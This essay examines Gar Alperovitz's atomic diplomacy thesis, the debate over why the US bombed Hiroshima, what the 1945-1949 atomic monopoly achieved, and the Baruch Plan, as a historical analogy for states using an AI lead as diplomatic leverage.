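# Alperovitz's atomic diplomacy thesis as an analogy for using an AI lead as leverage

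## Alperovitz's thesis and the dispute over Hiroshima

Atomic diplomacy means using possession of the atomic bomb, by open or implied threat, to win concessions from another state. The historian and political economist Gar Alperovitz popularized the phrase in his 1965 book *Atomic Diplomacy*. He argued that President Harry Truman and his advisers built their 1945 policy toward the Soviet Union around the bomb, and that the hope of influencing Moscow was a major reason they dropped it on Japan. Historians have disputed his argument ever since. Strategists now ask a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI), since a state with a large AI lead over a rival might hope to use it as leverage, which is the power to get a better bargain because the other side would fare worse without an agreement.

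The atomic bomb is the obvious case for studying whether a state that alone holds a powerful technology bargains with it, and whether the bargaining works. Only the United States had the bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, and the argument over this monopoly starts with what American leaders wanted from the weapon before they used it.

### The summer of 1945

Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. Truman, his vice president, took office knowing almost nothing about the bomb project, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave him his first full briefing on April 25. Germany surrendered on May 8. On July 16 scientists exploded the first atomic device at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in the Trinity test. The next day Truman, Stalin and Churchill opened their conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin.

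On July 26 the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender. An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on August 8, and a second bomb hit Nagasaki on August 9. The next day Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his throne, and it accepted the final terms on August 14. If the war had gone on, American troops would have landed on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, around November 1, and near Tokyo the following spring.

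### Alperovitz's argument

At Yalta in February 1945, the three Allied leaders signed a vague accord on the Polish government, when the Red Army already controlled Eastern Europe. In *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, a magazine summary of his book, Alperovitz argued that Roosevelt had meant to cooperate with Stalin, but that Truman quickly abandoned this course and campaigned to reduce or end Soviet influence in Europe. In late April, Truman had a sharp confrontation with Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. A sympathetic early notice in New Left Review lists two further kinds of pressure, a cut in American aid and an attempt to keep Western troops beyond the agreed line in Germany, neither of which moved Stalin.

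Alperovitz's central claim is that the pressure then eased because Stimson had persuaded Truman to wait. In his diary, Stimson called the bomb a "master card" and thought it a terrible thing to gamble for such high stakes without it. On May 16 he told Truman that they would probably hold more cards later. Truman sent Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's confidant, to Moscow to ease tensions. Alperovitz called this a strategy of delayed showdown, in which Truman would put off the quarrel over Eastern Europe until the bomb worked and then reopen it from a stronger position.

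Alperovitz's best evidence is the timing of Potsdam. Churchill wanted an early meeting and Truman kept putting it off. In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, Bernstein (1975) rejects much of the thesis but confirms from the diaries of Stimson and the diplomat Joseph Davies that Truman told both men he was waiting for the test. Truman also gave the federal budget as a reason, but he had no need to mention the bomb to Davies unless it mattered. On June 6 Truman and Stimson discussed what the Soviets might give in return for a share in atomic energy, and had in mind settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Truman learned at Potsdam that the test had succeeded, and told Stimson that the news gave him a wholly new confidence. Alperovitz concluded that the bomb accounted for much of the tougher American line there.

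This account centers on two advisers, Stimson and James Byrnes. Stimson was the more patient, and within weeks of Hiroshima he turned against using the bomb as leverage. Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July, was blunter. He had told Truman in the spring that the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms at the end of the war." The physicist Leo Szilard, who met Byrnes in May, recalled him saying that possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make Russia "more manageable in Europe."

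Alperovitz reasoned about Japan by elimination. American codebreakers were reading cables in which Japan's foreign minister sought Soviet mediation to end the war. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had advised Truman on June 18 that Soviet entry might well push the Japanese to surrender. Truman had told advisers that he had no great objection to letting the emperor stay. The Kyushu landing was still almost three months away when the United States bombed Hiroshima. In a review of a rival's book in The New York Review of Books, Alperovitz counted six alternatives to bombing a city, from a promise about the emperor to a demonstration of the bomb over empty ground, and argued that Truman could have tried several of them without risking any soldiers in a landing. He concluded that if American leaders knew all this and still hurried, they must have had another reason, which he identified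 as Russia.

In his 1965 article, Alperovitz was firm that the bomb had shaped diplomacy. He was more cautious about why the United States used it, writing that no final conclusion was yet possible, although the evidence strongly suggested a wish to impress the Soviets. Later summaries tend to omit this reservation.

The book was persuasive in large part because of its roughly 1,400 citations. Alperovitz relied most on Stimson's diary, but he also used unpublished parts of the diaries of Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, and Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff. His 1985 edition of *Atomic Diplomacy* added a sixty-page introduction on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then he had Truman's Potsdam diary, which came to light around 1980. On July 17, after Stalin promised to enter the war in mid-August, Truman had written, "Fini Japs when that comes about." Alperovitz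 changed little in response to his critics, but said he would now stress Byrnes more.

Alperovitz worked with seven collaborators on his 1995 book, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, which ran to more than 800 pages. He defended it that year in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where he reduced the matter to whether Truman had been advised that other options would probably end the war without an invasion, and whether Truman had understood that advice. Alperovitz answered yes to both.

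### The orthodox reply and Bernstein's alternative

Orthodox historians hold that Truman used the bomb to end the war quickly, while revisionists argue that relations with the Soviet Union, or some other aim, played a large or leading part in his decision. Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) set out the orthodox case publicly after early critics had attacked the bombings. Herbert Feis, a historian and longtime government adviser, developed that case into a scholarly account in *Japan Subdued* (1961).

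Feis and Alperovitz both accepted the 1946 finding of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bomb, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Feis thought the bombing was justified anyway, because American leaders believed it would end the war soonest and save perhaps tens of thousands of American lives. On diplomacy, he wrote that the light of the explosion reached the Potsdam conference rooms only as "a distant gleam." Alperovitz complained that Feis described the other options but never asked why Truman didn't try them. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Russia was the reason.

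Barton Bernstein, a Stanford historian who was no admirer of Truman's foreign policy, argued instead that nobody tried the alternatives because nobody in authority was trying to avoid using the bomb. Roosevelt's officials had assumed from the start that they would use it once they had it, and Truman inherited both the officials and the assumption. The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy, discussed how to use the bomb, not whether to use it. Bernstein examined each alternative and found that it had looked slower or riskier to the men concerned. A demonstration might fail and stiffen Japanese resistance. A promise about the emperor might look like weakness in Tokyo and lose Truman support at home. Conventional war would kill more Americans, and hardly anyone in power had moral qualms about using the bomb instead.

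Bernstein argues that the effect on Moscow was "a bonus" and that the United States would have dropped the bombs in the same way even if the Soviet Union had not been a factor. But he thinks the expected bonus still had some influence. If Truman's advisers had expected the bombing to damage their postwar aims, they would probably have reconsidered the alternatives. Because they expected it to help, they had one less reason to do so.

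Bernstein also disputed Alperovitz's claim of a delayed showdown. He found no record of Stimson recommending one on or about April 25, when Alperovitz said the idea originated. He read the May entries as advice to hold off some negotiations until the test showed whether Truman would have to make concessions, which falls well short of a plan for a later confrontation. The dates support Bernstein, since Truman knew that no bomb could fall on Japan before early August and so could not have timed a July conference to follow its use in combat. Alperovitz's explanation, as the historian D. C. Watt summarized it in The Spectator's *Raise You!* (1966), was that the technical timetable slipped behind the political one and Truman had to go to Potsdam without the extra strength. Neither account undermines the milder claim that Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he met Stalin.

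Some administrative evidence about motive counts against Alperovitz. Planners expected to drop at least three bombs in August and more in September, and Truman left his domestic officials so unprepared for peace that the surrender disrupted his economic program. These facts suggest that Truman did not know Japan was about to give up. Stimson does not seem to have been trying to preserve the chance to use the bomb, either. He did help postpone a public promise about the emperor in late May, which Alperovitz emphasized. But on July 16, when he learned of Japan's approaches to Moscow, he asked for a prompt warning to Japan before any atomic attack. Byrnes then removed the promise about the emperor from the Potsdam text after Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, warned that it might backfire in Japan and at home. The military chiefs also wanted it removed, for their own reasons.

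Walker's 1990 survey of the literature, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, records Alperovitz's reply. Alperovitz said that Japan's collapse had given Truman plenty of room to leave Roosevelt's course, and that advisers including Leahy and Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard had told Truman he did not need the bomb. Without an overriding military necessity, he argued, only diplomacy could explain the haste. This answers only part of Bernstein's argument. Bernstein did think Truman had little room to change course, but his larger point was that Truman did not want to. Alperovitz's argument also depends on ruling out every other motive, and several remain possible, including momentum, fear of Congress, indifference to the deaths of Japanese civilians and the wish to spare even a few thousand American soldiers.

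### The charge that Alperovitz misused his sources

The historian Robert Maddox checked the footnotes of *Atomic Diplomacy* and in 1973 called the book "creative writing". Kort (2007), in *The Historiography of Hiroshima*, repeats two of his examples. Truman was talking about a possible Soviet boycott of the founding conference of the United Nations when he said in April 1945 that the Soviets could "go to hell", but Alperovitz had him saying it about their refusing to give way over the Polish government. Alperovitz also left words out when he quoted a remark by Byrnes about dictating terms, which Maddox read as referring to terms for Japan.

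The second example matters more because the thesis relies heavily on the Byrnes remark. Szilard's recollection of it is also shaky. Bernstein noticed that in Szilard's 1960 retelling, Byrnes spoke only of possessing the bomb, not demonstrating it. (Byrnes reportedly denied the original version.) The difference is important because a Secretary of State who expects possession to make Russia manageable is thinking about leverage, but he does not need to bomb Hiroshima to get it. Alperovitz also cites General Dwight Eisenhower, who said years later that he had objected to the bombing when Stimson told him of it, but Bernstein argued in 1987 that Eisenhower had not.

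Watt had already accused Alperovitz of special pleading for treating the sudden end of American wartime aid in August 1945 as pressure on Moscow, although it hit Britain just as hard. But Watt also thought Alperovitz was "on to something," and that still seems about right. Maddox's examples make the book less trustworthy, but they don't undermine the evidence in Stimson's diary for May and June, which Bernstein read himself and quotes at length.

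### New evidence on Japan, and where opinion settled

From the 1990s, critics focused on the claim that Japan was ready to surrender. Michael Kort, a Boston University historian of the Soviet Union and the Cold War, believes their work led to the collapse of revisionism as a whole. Edward Drea used intercepted military messages to show that by early August Japan had almost twice as many defenders on Kyushu as American planners had expected. Robert Newman reread the interrogations behind the Strategic Bombing Survey and found that they contradicted its famous conclusion that Japan would have surrendered before November even without the atomic bombs. Bernstein came to agree that the Survey had not substantiated this claim. Ian Buruma and Herbert Bix, both cited in an overview for the Association for Asian Studies, thought that Japan would probably have fought on even with a guarantee for the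 emperor.

This weakens Alperovitz's elimination argument, which needs alternatives that would have worked, or that Truman at least had good reason to think would work. It bears much less on whether American leaders valued the bomb as leverage. Kort overreaches when he endorses the historian Wilson Miscamble's verdict that atomic diplomacy belongs in the "historical dustbin." He gets there by separating what Byrnes did from what Byrnes "may have said" in a few instances, but what a Secretary of State tells his colleagues he hopes to do with a weapon is evidence about his policy, even if the policy fails. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa also made a revisionist case in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), arguing that Truman hurried to use the bomb to end the war before the Soviets could join it. Unlike Alperovitz, he held that Japan was not prepared to surrender before August 6. Kort replies that Truman wanted the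 Soviets to enter the war and was pleased when they did.

Truman's diary and letters do not settle the dispute, and Walker calls them fascinating but inconclusive. In his diary on July 17, Truman expected Soviet entry into the war to finish Japan. The next day he wrote that the Japanese would surrender before the Russians came in, once "Manhattan" (the atomic bomb) appeared over their homeland. He also told his wife that day that the war would now end a year sooner.

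J. Samuel Walker is the closest the field has to a neutral judge. His 1990 survey found a consensus, dating from the mid-1970s, that Truman used the bomb primarily for military reasons and secondarily for diplomatic ones. Walker credited Alperovitz with making historians take the diplomatic reasons seriously, but wrote that no scholar accepted his thesis in full. At that point Walker also thought it clear that the United States could have avoided an invasion without the bomb. He later moderated his view of the Japanese side of the question. Reviewing Richard Frank's *Downfall* in 1999, he wrote that Frank had decisively refuted the revisionists' favorite belief, that Japan wanted peace and the United States prolonged the war by insisting on unconditional surrender. He found Alperovitz's 1995 book thoughtful and original but unconvincing.

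The balance has probably not moved much since 2015. Some recent work examines how much Truman understood in the first place. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a set of documents accompanying his book on Truman, Wellerstein points out that the briefing of April 25 lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Truman could hardly have absorbed so much new and surprising material. If so, it is harder to believe that Truman had a finely calculated strategy dating from that week. The point has little bearing on Stimson or Byrnes, who had known about the bomb for longer.

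### Motive, attempt and success

The dispute mixes three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that American leaders used the bomb on Japan partly or mainly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. The second is that they tried to bargain with the bomb, before or after Hiroshima. The third is that the attempt succeeded, meaning that the Soviets gave up something they would otherwise have kept.

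In *Dubious Victory* (1973), Lisle Rose separated the motive for bombing Hiroshima from the later attempt to use the bomb as leverage. He denied that Truman bombed the city for political reasons or practiced atomic diplomacy at Potsdam, but he condemned the administration for trying to extract diplomatic gains from its monopoly after the war. A government with an AI lead could likewise try to bargain with it without ever having used it on anyone. The comparison with AI therefore depends far more on whether the United States tried to use its monopoly as leverage, and whether it succeeded, than on the motive for Hiroshima, which has received most of the scholarly attention. These historians offer less evidence on whether the attempt succeeded, partly because several of them, including Alperovitz, ended their accounts in 1945.

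| Historian | Motive | Attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alperovitz | Yes, and probably the main one | Yes, from the spring of 1945 | Some Soviet concessions in August, then deadlock |
| Feis | Not the deciding one | Hardly visible at Potsdam | Makes no such claim |
| Bernstein | Secondary, a bonus | Yes, through implied threats | Very little |
| Walker | Secondary | Yes, on the consensus he reports | Gives no verdict |
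| Maddox | No | No, up to and including Potsdam | Does not arise |
| Kort | No | No | Does not arise |

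## What the atomic monopoly won, 1945 to 1949

If the bomb gave the United States leverage, the Soviets should have made concessions during the atomic monopoly. Stimson had done much to raise Truman's hopes for the bomb as a "master card," but he had stopped believing in it by the day the first serious test of that leverage began.

### Stimson's change of mind

In June 1945 Stimson wanted settlements in Eastern Europe and Manchuria in exchange for atomic information. At Potsdam he sought a larger concession, political change inside the Soviet Union. *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, a paper he gave Truman on July 21, argued that no international body could safely control atomic energy while a secret police governed one of its leading members. It recommended that the United States go slowly in sharing what it knew and look for ways to use its "head-start" to move the Soviets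 toward free speech and the other liberties in their own constitution. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, agreed with Stimson's analysis but doubted that anything would make the Soviet Union change its system. Truman returned the paper the next day and said he agreed with it.

Seven weeks later Stimson had reversed himself. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (September 11, 1945), he wrote that the bomb could not serve as a "direct lever" for change inside Russia, because the Soviets would resent a demand for reform so much that reform would become less likely. He also warned that continuing to negotiate with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust and make the Soviets work harder on their own bomb. He guessed that they would need four to twenty years to build one, and thought the exact figure mattered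 far less than whether they would be willing partners by then.

Stimson proposed a direct offer to Moscow instead. The United States would stop making and improving bombs, and lock away those it had, if the Soviets and the British accepted matching limits and all three agreed never to use a bomb without the others' consent. He still called America's achievement in building the bomb a "most potent lever" for getting such an offer accepted, but he no longer wanted to tie the bomb to demands about Soviet internal rule or use it as a threat at the peace talks.

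### London and Moscow

Those peace talks opened in London the same day. The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met to draft treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, refused to discuss treaties for Romania and Bulgaria until the pro-Soviet governments there included a broader range of democratic parties.

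The closest Byrnes seems to have come to an open atomic threat was a joke he made to Molotov at a reception. According to Byrnes's aide Walter Brown, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that he would pull out a bomb if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

Stalin directed Molotov by cable, and the Russian historian Pechatnov published much of the exchange in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (1999). On September 12 Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania. The next day he added that a breakdown was nothing to fear. If the Western Allies signed a treaty with Italy on their own, the Soviets would have a precedent for doing the same with Romania and Bulgaria.

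On September 21 Stalin reprimanded Molotov for having let France and China join the discussion of every treaty, which left the Soviets outnumbered. Molotov then insisted on undoing the arrangement, and the conference stalled over procedure. Byrnes offered a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Molotov was interested, but Stalin saw it as a scheme to give the United States a lasting role in Europe. Late in the month Molotov was still willing to deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, but they did not, and the conference ended in early October without a communiqué.

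Pechatnov believes that Stalin was especially tough because he saw toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb. That is plausible, but the London cables Pechatnov quotes are about Romania, Japan, Italy's colonies and procedure, and none mentions the bomb. Stalin regarded control of Eastern Europe as vital and would probably have held on to it whether or not the Americans had the bomb. The London conference is therefore better evidence that the bomb failed to move him than that it made him tougher. The Soviets also left without getting what they wanted, including a trusteeship over part of Libya and a real share in running occupied Japan.

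Alperovitz thought atomic diplomacy had some success in the weeks before the London conference. Gill, who reviewed his book sympathetically, says the Soviets were briefly willing to yield after Hiroshima, but that this ended at the conference. The best example is Bulgaria's election, which the authorities postponed from August to November after Western protests. Pro-Soviet forces then won it, so the West gained only a delay of about twelve weeks.

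Byrnes then proposed a December meeting in Moscow of the three main Allies, without France and China, and did not clear the idea with Bevin first. He hoped to get further with Stalin than he had with Molotov. On December 9 Stalin told his closest colleagues that "tenacity" had won them this retreat and that they should follow the same policy in Moscow.

Stalin's approach worked fairly well. The Soviets accepted small changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, which opened the way to Western recognition of both. They also got an Allied council for Japan. In return they agreed to a larger peace conference and to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

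The chemist and atomic adviser James Conant traveled to Moscow for the talks. *Man of the Hour*, a biography of Conant, calls the meeting Byrnes's "last-ditch effort at atomic diplomacy." If so, it was a mild effort, since Byrnes was now offering to discuss control of the bomb. He got very little in the Balkans. At a Kremlin reception on Christmas Eve, Molotov joked that Conant might have a bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off and said the subject was too serious for jokes. Truman thought Byrnes had given away too much, and later said he had told Byrnes to stop "babying the Soviets."

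### Stalin's two policies

The historian David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* from Soviet sources and interviews with the people who built the Soviet weapon. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he describes two Soviet priorities after Hiroshima: building a bomb as fast as possible and, in the meantime, denying the United States any diplomatic gain by showing that the Soviet Union would not be intimidated. In 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

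Stalin could keep up this pose because the Americans were sending their soldiers home and he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years off. American pressure was also less organized than he had feared. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes his finding that Washington devised "no clear strategy" for using the bomb to win concessions. A defender of atomic diplomacy could reply that the Americans never properly tried it, though Stalin expected threats and had already decided how he would respond to a more open attempt. Holloway thinks Stalin's policy also broke up the wartime alliance faster than Stalin intended and helped push the Western states into forming NATO.

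The Soviet Union made an enormous effort to build a bomb behind its show of indifference. Its project had perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to run a crash program, and in January 1946 he told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. The Soviet Union did this just after a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people.

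Spies helped the Soviets build their bomb, though less than many Americans came to believe. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb followed that design. Without the stolen information, they could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to estimates in Carnegie Quarterly, so espionage saved them roughly two or three years.

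The historian Michael Gordin, speaking at the Carnegie Council in 2010 about his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, stressed how much information about the bomb the Americans themselves had published. The Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, came out on August 12, 1945, and the Soviets translated it and circulated it widely. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the greatest secret, that a bomb would work.

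### How long the lead would last

American forecasts of the monopoly's length ran from two years to forty, and some people thought it would never end. Gordin points out that forecasters had only two examples, the Americans, who had built a bomb in about three and a half years, and the Germans, who had failed to build one. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union, and between September 1945 and September 1947 it had no central intelligence agency either. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues' work tended to predict about five years. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, told Congress it would be two and a half.

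General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineering, and he also had a reason he couldn't give in public, which was that he had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium during the war. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before 1939, so there could be much more to find. Groves was right that uranium would be the bottleneck. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get enough, but in 1946 they found large deposits in their own zone of Germany.

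On August 29, 1949, the Soviets exploded their first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. American aircraft detected its fallout over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the test on September 23. Most forecasters at the time expected a Soviet bomb to take another five to ten years. But the test was behind the Soviets' own schedule, since Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947 and then lost a year to reactor trouble.

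### The stockpile and preventive war

The United States also had far fewer atomic bombs during its monopoly than outsiders assumed. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), with a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics. The official figures are the better guide because they come from the department responsible for building the weapons. The last column shows how many bombs American planners wanted for a war with the Soviet Union.

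| Year | Official stockpile | Gartner's count | Bombs in that year's war plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 34, on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 133, on 70 cities |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 220, on 104 cities |

According to official figures, the United States never had as many bombs as its plans required. Stalin knew from Fuchs that the stockpile was small.

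The account of the war plans comes from Mark Bell's study of the American case, *The Foundations of a New World Order* (2021). According to the study, many Americans wanted to strike before the monopoly ended. Journalists, senators and senior officers argued for preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from catching up. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home.

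Bell says only briefly that practical, strategic and moral objections kept these ideas from becoming policy, but his evidence shows how strong the practical objections were. American forces had shrunk from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Planners assumed that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe and that the first atomic strikes would do only limited damage to the Soviet war effort. The United States would then have to build more bombs and bombers and gradually destroy Soviet industry. Planners expected to win, but only after losing the countries they most wanted to protect. Forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb did not help the advocates either. Anyone who accepted Groves's forecast had no reason to hurry, while anyone who expected a Soviet bomb within five years had to strike soon, with only 13 bombs in 1947 or 50 in 1948.

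### What the bomb did for the United States

Bell still concludes that the bomb was extremely useful to American leaders. He uses the documents to ask how officials thought about the weapon and what they would have done without it, and finds that it let them send most of the army home and still promise to defend Western Europe. The money they saved on troops helped pay for the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt Western Europe's economies. In 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, called the time before any rival could match American weapons "our years of opportunity."

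These were real gains, but they came from deterrence, which stops another state from acting. Byrnes had wanted compellence, which uses a threat to make another state change what it is already doing. Bell's best example of compellence is Iran, where the Soviets kept troops in 1946 and then withdrew them. Truman claimed after leaving office that a nuclear threat had forced them out, but historians have found no record of such a threat, so his claim is mainly evidence of what he came to believe about the bomb.

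The monopoly's effect in Berlin is harder to judge. When the Soviets blockaded the western half of the city in 1948, the United States sent two squadrons of B-29 bombers to Britain and described them as "atomic capable," but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted eleven months, while the Western Allies supplied the city by air. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade or end it quickly, though it may have discouraged the Soviets from attacking the supply planes. Bell calls his conclusions tentative because so much else changed in 1945 that the effect of the bomb is hard to isolate.

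Two statistical studies from 2013 reach opposite conclusions about nuclear coercion in general. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states got their way about a fifth of the time, and states without nuclear weapons about a third. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that targets doubt nuclear threats over anything short of survival because carrying them out would do the threatening state too much harm.

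In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear-armed states. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each state's side, which gave 52 cases. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals a little over half the time, compared with about 15 percent of the time for the state with the smaller one. Kroenig argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater ones.

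The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define success differently. Kroenig can count a state as a winner for merely holding on to what it has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful demands for change. Both results have limitations. States may save nuclear threats for the hardest disputes, which would make the weapons look weaker than they are, and the states with larger arsenals in Kroenig's cases were usually stronger in other ways too. Sechser and Fuhrmann are the better guide to the monopoly years, because Kroenig's cases all involve two nuclear powers, and so start only after the monopoly had ended, and because Byrnes wanted change in Romania and Bulgaria. But Sechser and Fuhrmann leave out unspoken pressure, which was nearly all that Byrnes applied.

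### Bargaining with a lead that is closing

An example with invented numbers shows why a temporary lead is hard to use in bargaining. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units a year. If they fail to agree, the leader gets 70, the rival gets 20, and the quarrel destroys the other 10. The leader will refuse anything below 70 and the rival anything below 20, so any deal gives the leader between 70 and 80. Say they settle on 75 for the leader and 25 for the rival.

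Once the rival catches up, each side would get 45 without a deal, so the leader's range falls to between 45 and 55. The old deal no longer holds, because it gives the rival 25 and the rival could get 45 by walking away.

A rival that sees this coming may refuse a deal at the start. Suppose the deal would bind both sides for ten years, but the lead will last only four. If the rival holds out, it gets 20 a year for four years and then, after an even settlement at parity, 50 a year for six. That averages 38 a year, so it will turn down 25 even while it is weak. The leader would average 58 by the same arithmetic, so both sides could accept a deal that gives the leader between 58 and 62. But a leader that expects its lead to last the full ten years, as Groves would have, will insist on at least 70. The two sides then want at least 108 between them, and no deal is possible because only 100 is available.

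A state with a temporary lead therefore does best to use it early to secure gains that will outlast it. The North Atlantic Treaty, which the United States and eleven other countries signed in 1949, lasted because its members still wanted it after the Soviet test. By contrast, a freer government in Romania would have needed American pressure for as long as the Red Army stayed nearby.

The example also treats the length of the lead as fixed, whereas Stimson warned that threats would shorten it. Holloway doubts that gentler treatment would have changed much. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that when he began his book, he believed an early, frank approach to Stalin might have led to cooperation, but by the end he thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

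## The Baruch Plan and proposals for international control of AI

In June 1946 the United States offered conditionally to give up its atomic bombs. It proposed international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under an international body with powers to inspect or own it. Byrnes had accepted the idea the previous December, after he saw that the American atomic monopoly was not helping him in negotiations. The United States was still using the monopoly to bargain, because its offer required the Soviets to open their territory to inspectors and stop work on their own bomb.

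### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

Any such agreement must set the order in which the parties disclose information, submit to inspection and give things up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written for people who want to govern AI, trace this staging to Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science and then admit inspectors to their mines and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Before Byrnes took the plan to Moscow in December, the State Department changed it so that the parties could start one stage before finishing the previous one.

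In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out a full proposal. The committee relied on consultants including David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which they finished in March.

The consultants believed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could keep civilian power plants, using fuel that the agency had "denatured" so that nobody could make weapons from it. Scientists at the time thought this was possible, but it is not. The agency would also do its own weapons research. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history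 published by the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that the consultants wanted the agency's staff at the forefront of the field because mere enforcers would not recognize a threat.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that the international agency spread its nuclear plants among several countries, so that no country would be left holding all of them if the scheme collapsed. This balance was meant to make countries less afraid to join.

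Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American position at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted the choice. Baruch may have wanted to be more than a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He may also have wanted to protect private industry and to limit the damage to the United States if the Soviets broke the agreement.

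Baruch made four important changes. He returned mining and refining to private companies, under license and inspection. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. He wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block a punishment in the Security Council. He also called for an early survey of Soviet resources.

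### Who would give up what, and when

The Baruch Plan began with the survey, and the United States would disclose nothing comparable at that point. Both countries would then give up information about their plants, and later the plants themselves, in stages. The United States would hand over its bombs last. Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, complained mainly that the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process.

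If the United States had abandoned the process after the survey, it would still have had its nine bombs, its plants and its scientists. It would also have known where the Soviets got their uranium, and the Soviets could not have made that secret again. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the United States could have quit partway and lost very little, while Baruch was demanding that the Soviets give up their open veto.

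In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice president, told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both cards immediately, after which Washington would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game."

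The two Soviet bargaining cards Wallace described were weak, but they were probably worth more than he knew. An honest survey would have revealed the German uranium that undercut Groves's forecast of a long monopoly. It would also have given American planners some targets for an air attack on the Soviet Union, which they had great difficulty choosing. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about the Soviet project might even have prompted a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan or have their atomic facilities bombed. This would have turned an offer of international control into open atomic diplomacy.

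Serious talks might also have revealed how few bombs Washington had, or exposed Groves's effort to buy up the world's uranium. And while the two sides were discussing how to abolish the bomb, American diplomats could not easily use it as leverage on other issues.

### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 by proposing the opposite order. All countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle information exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain.

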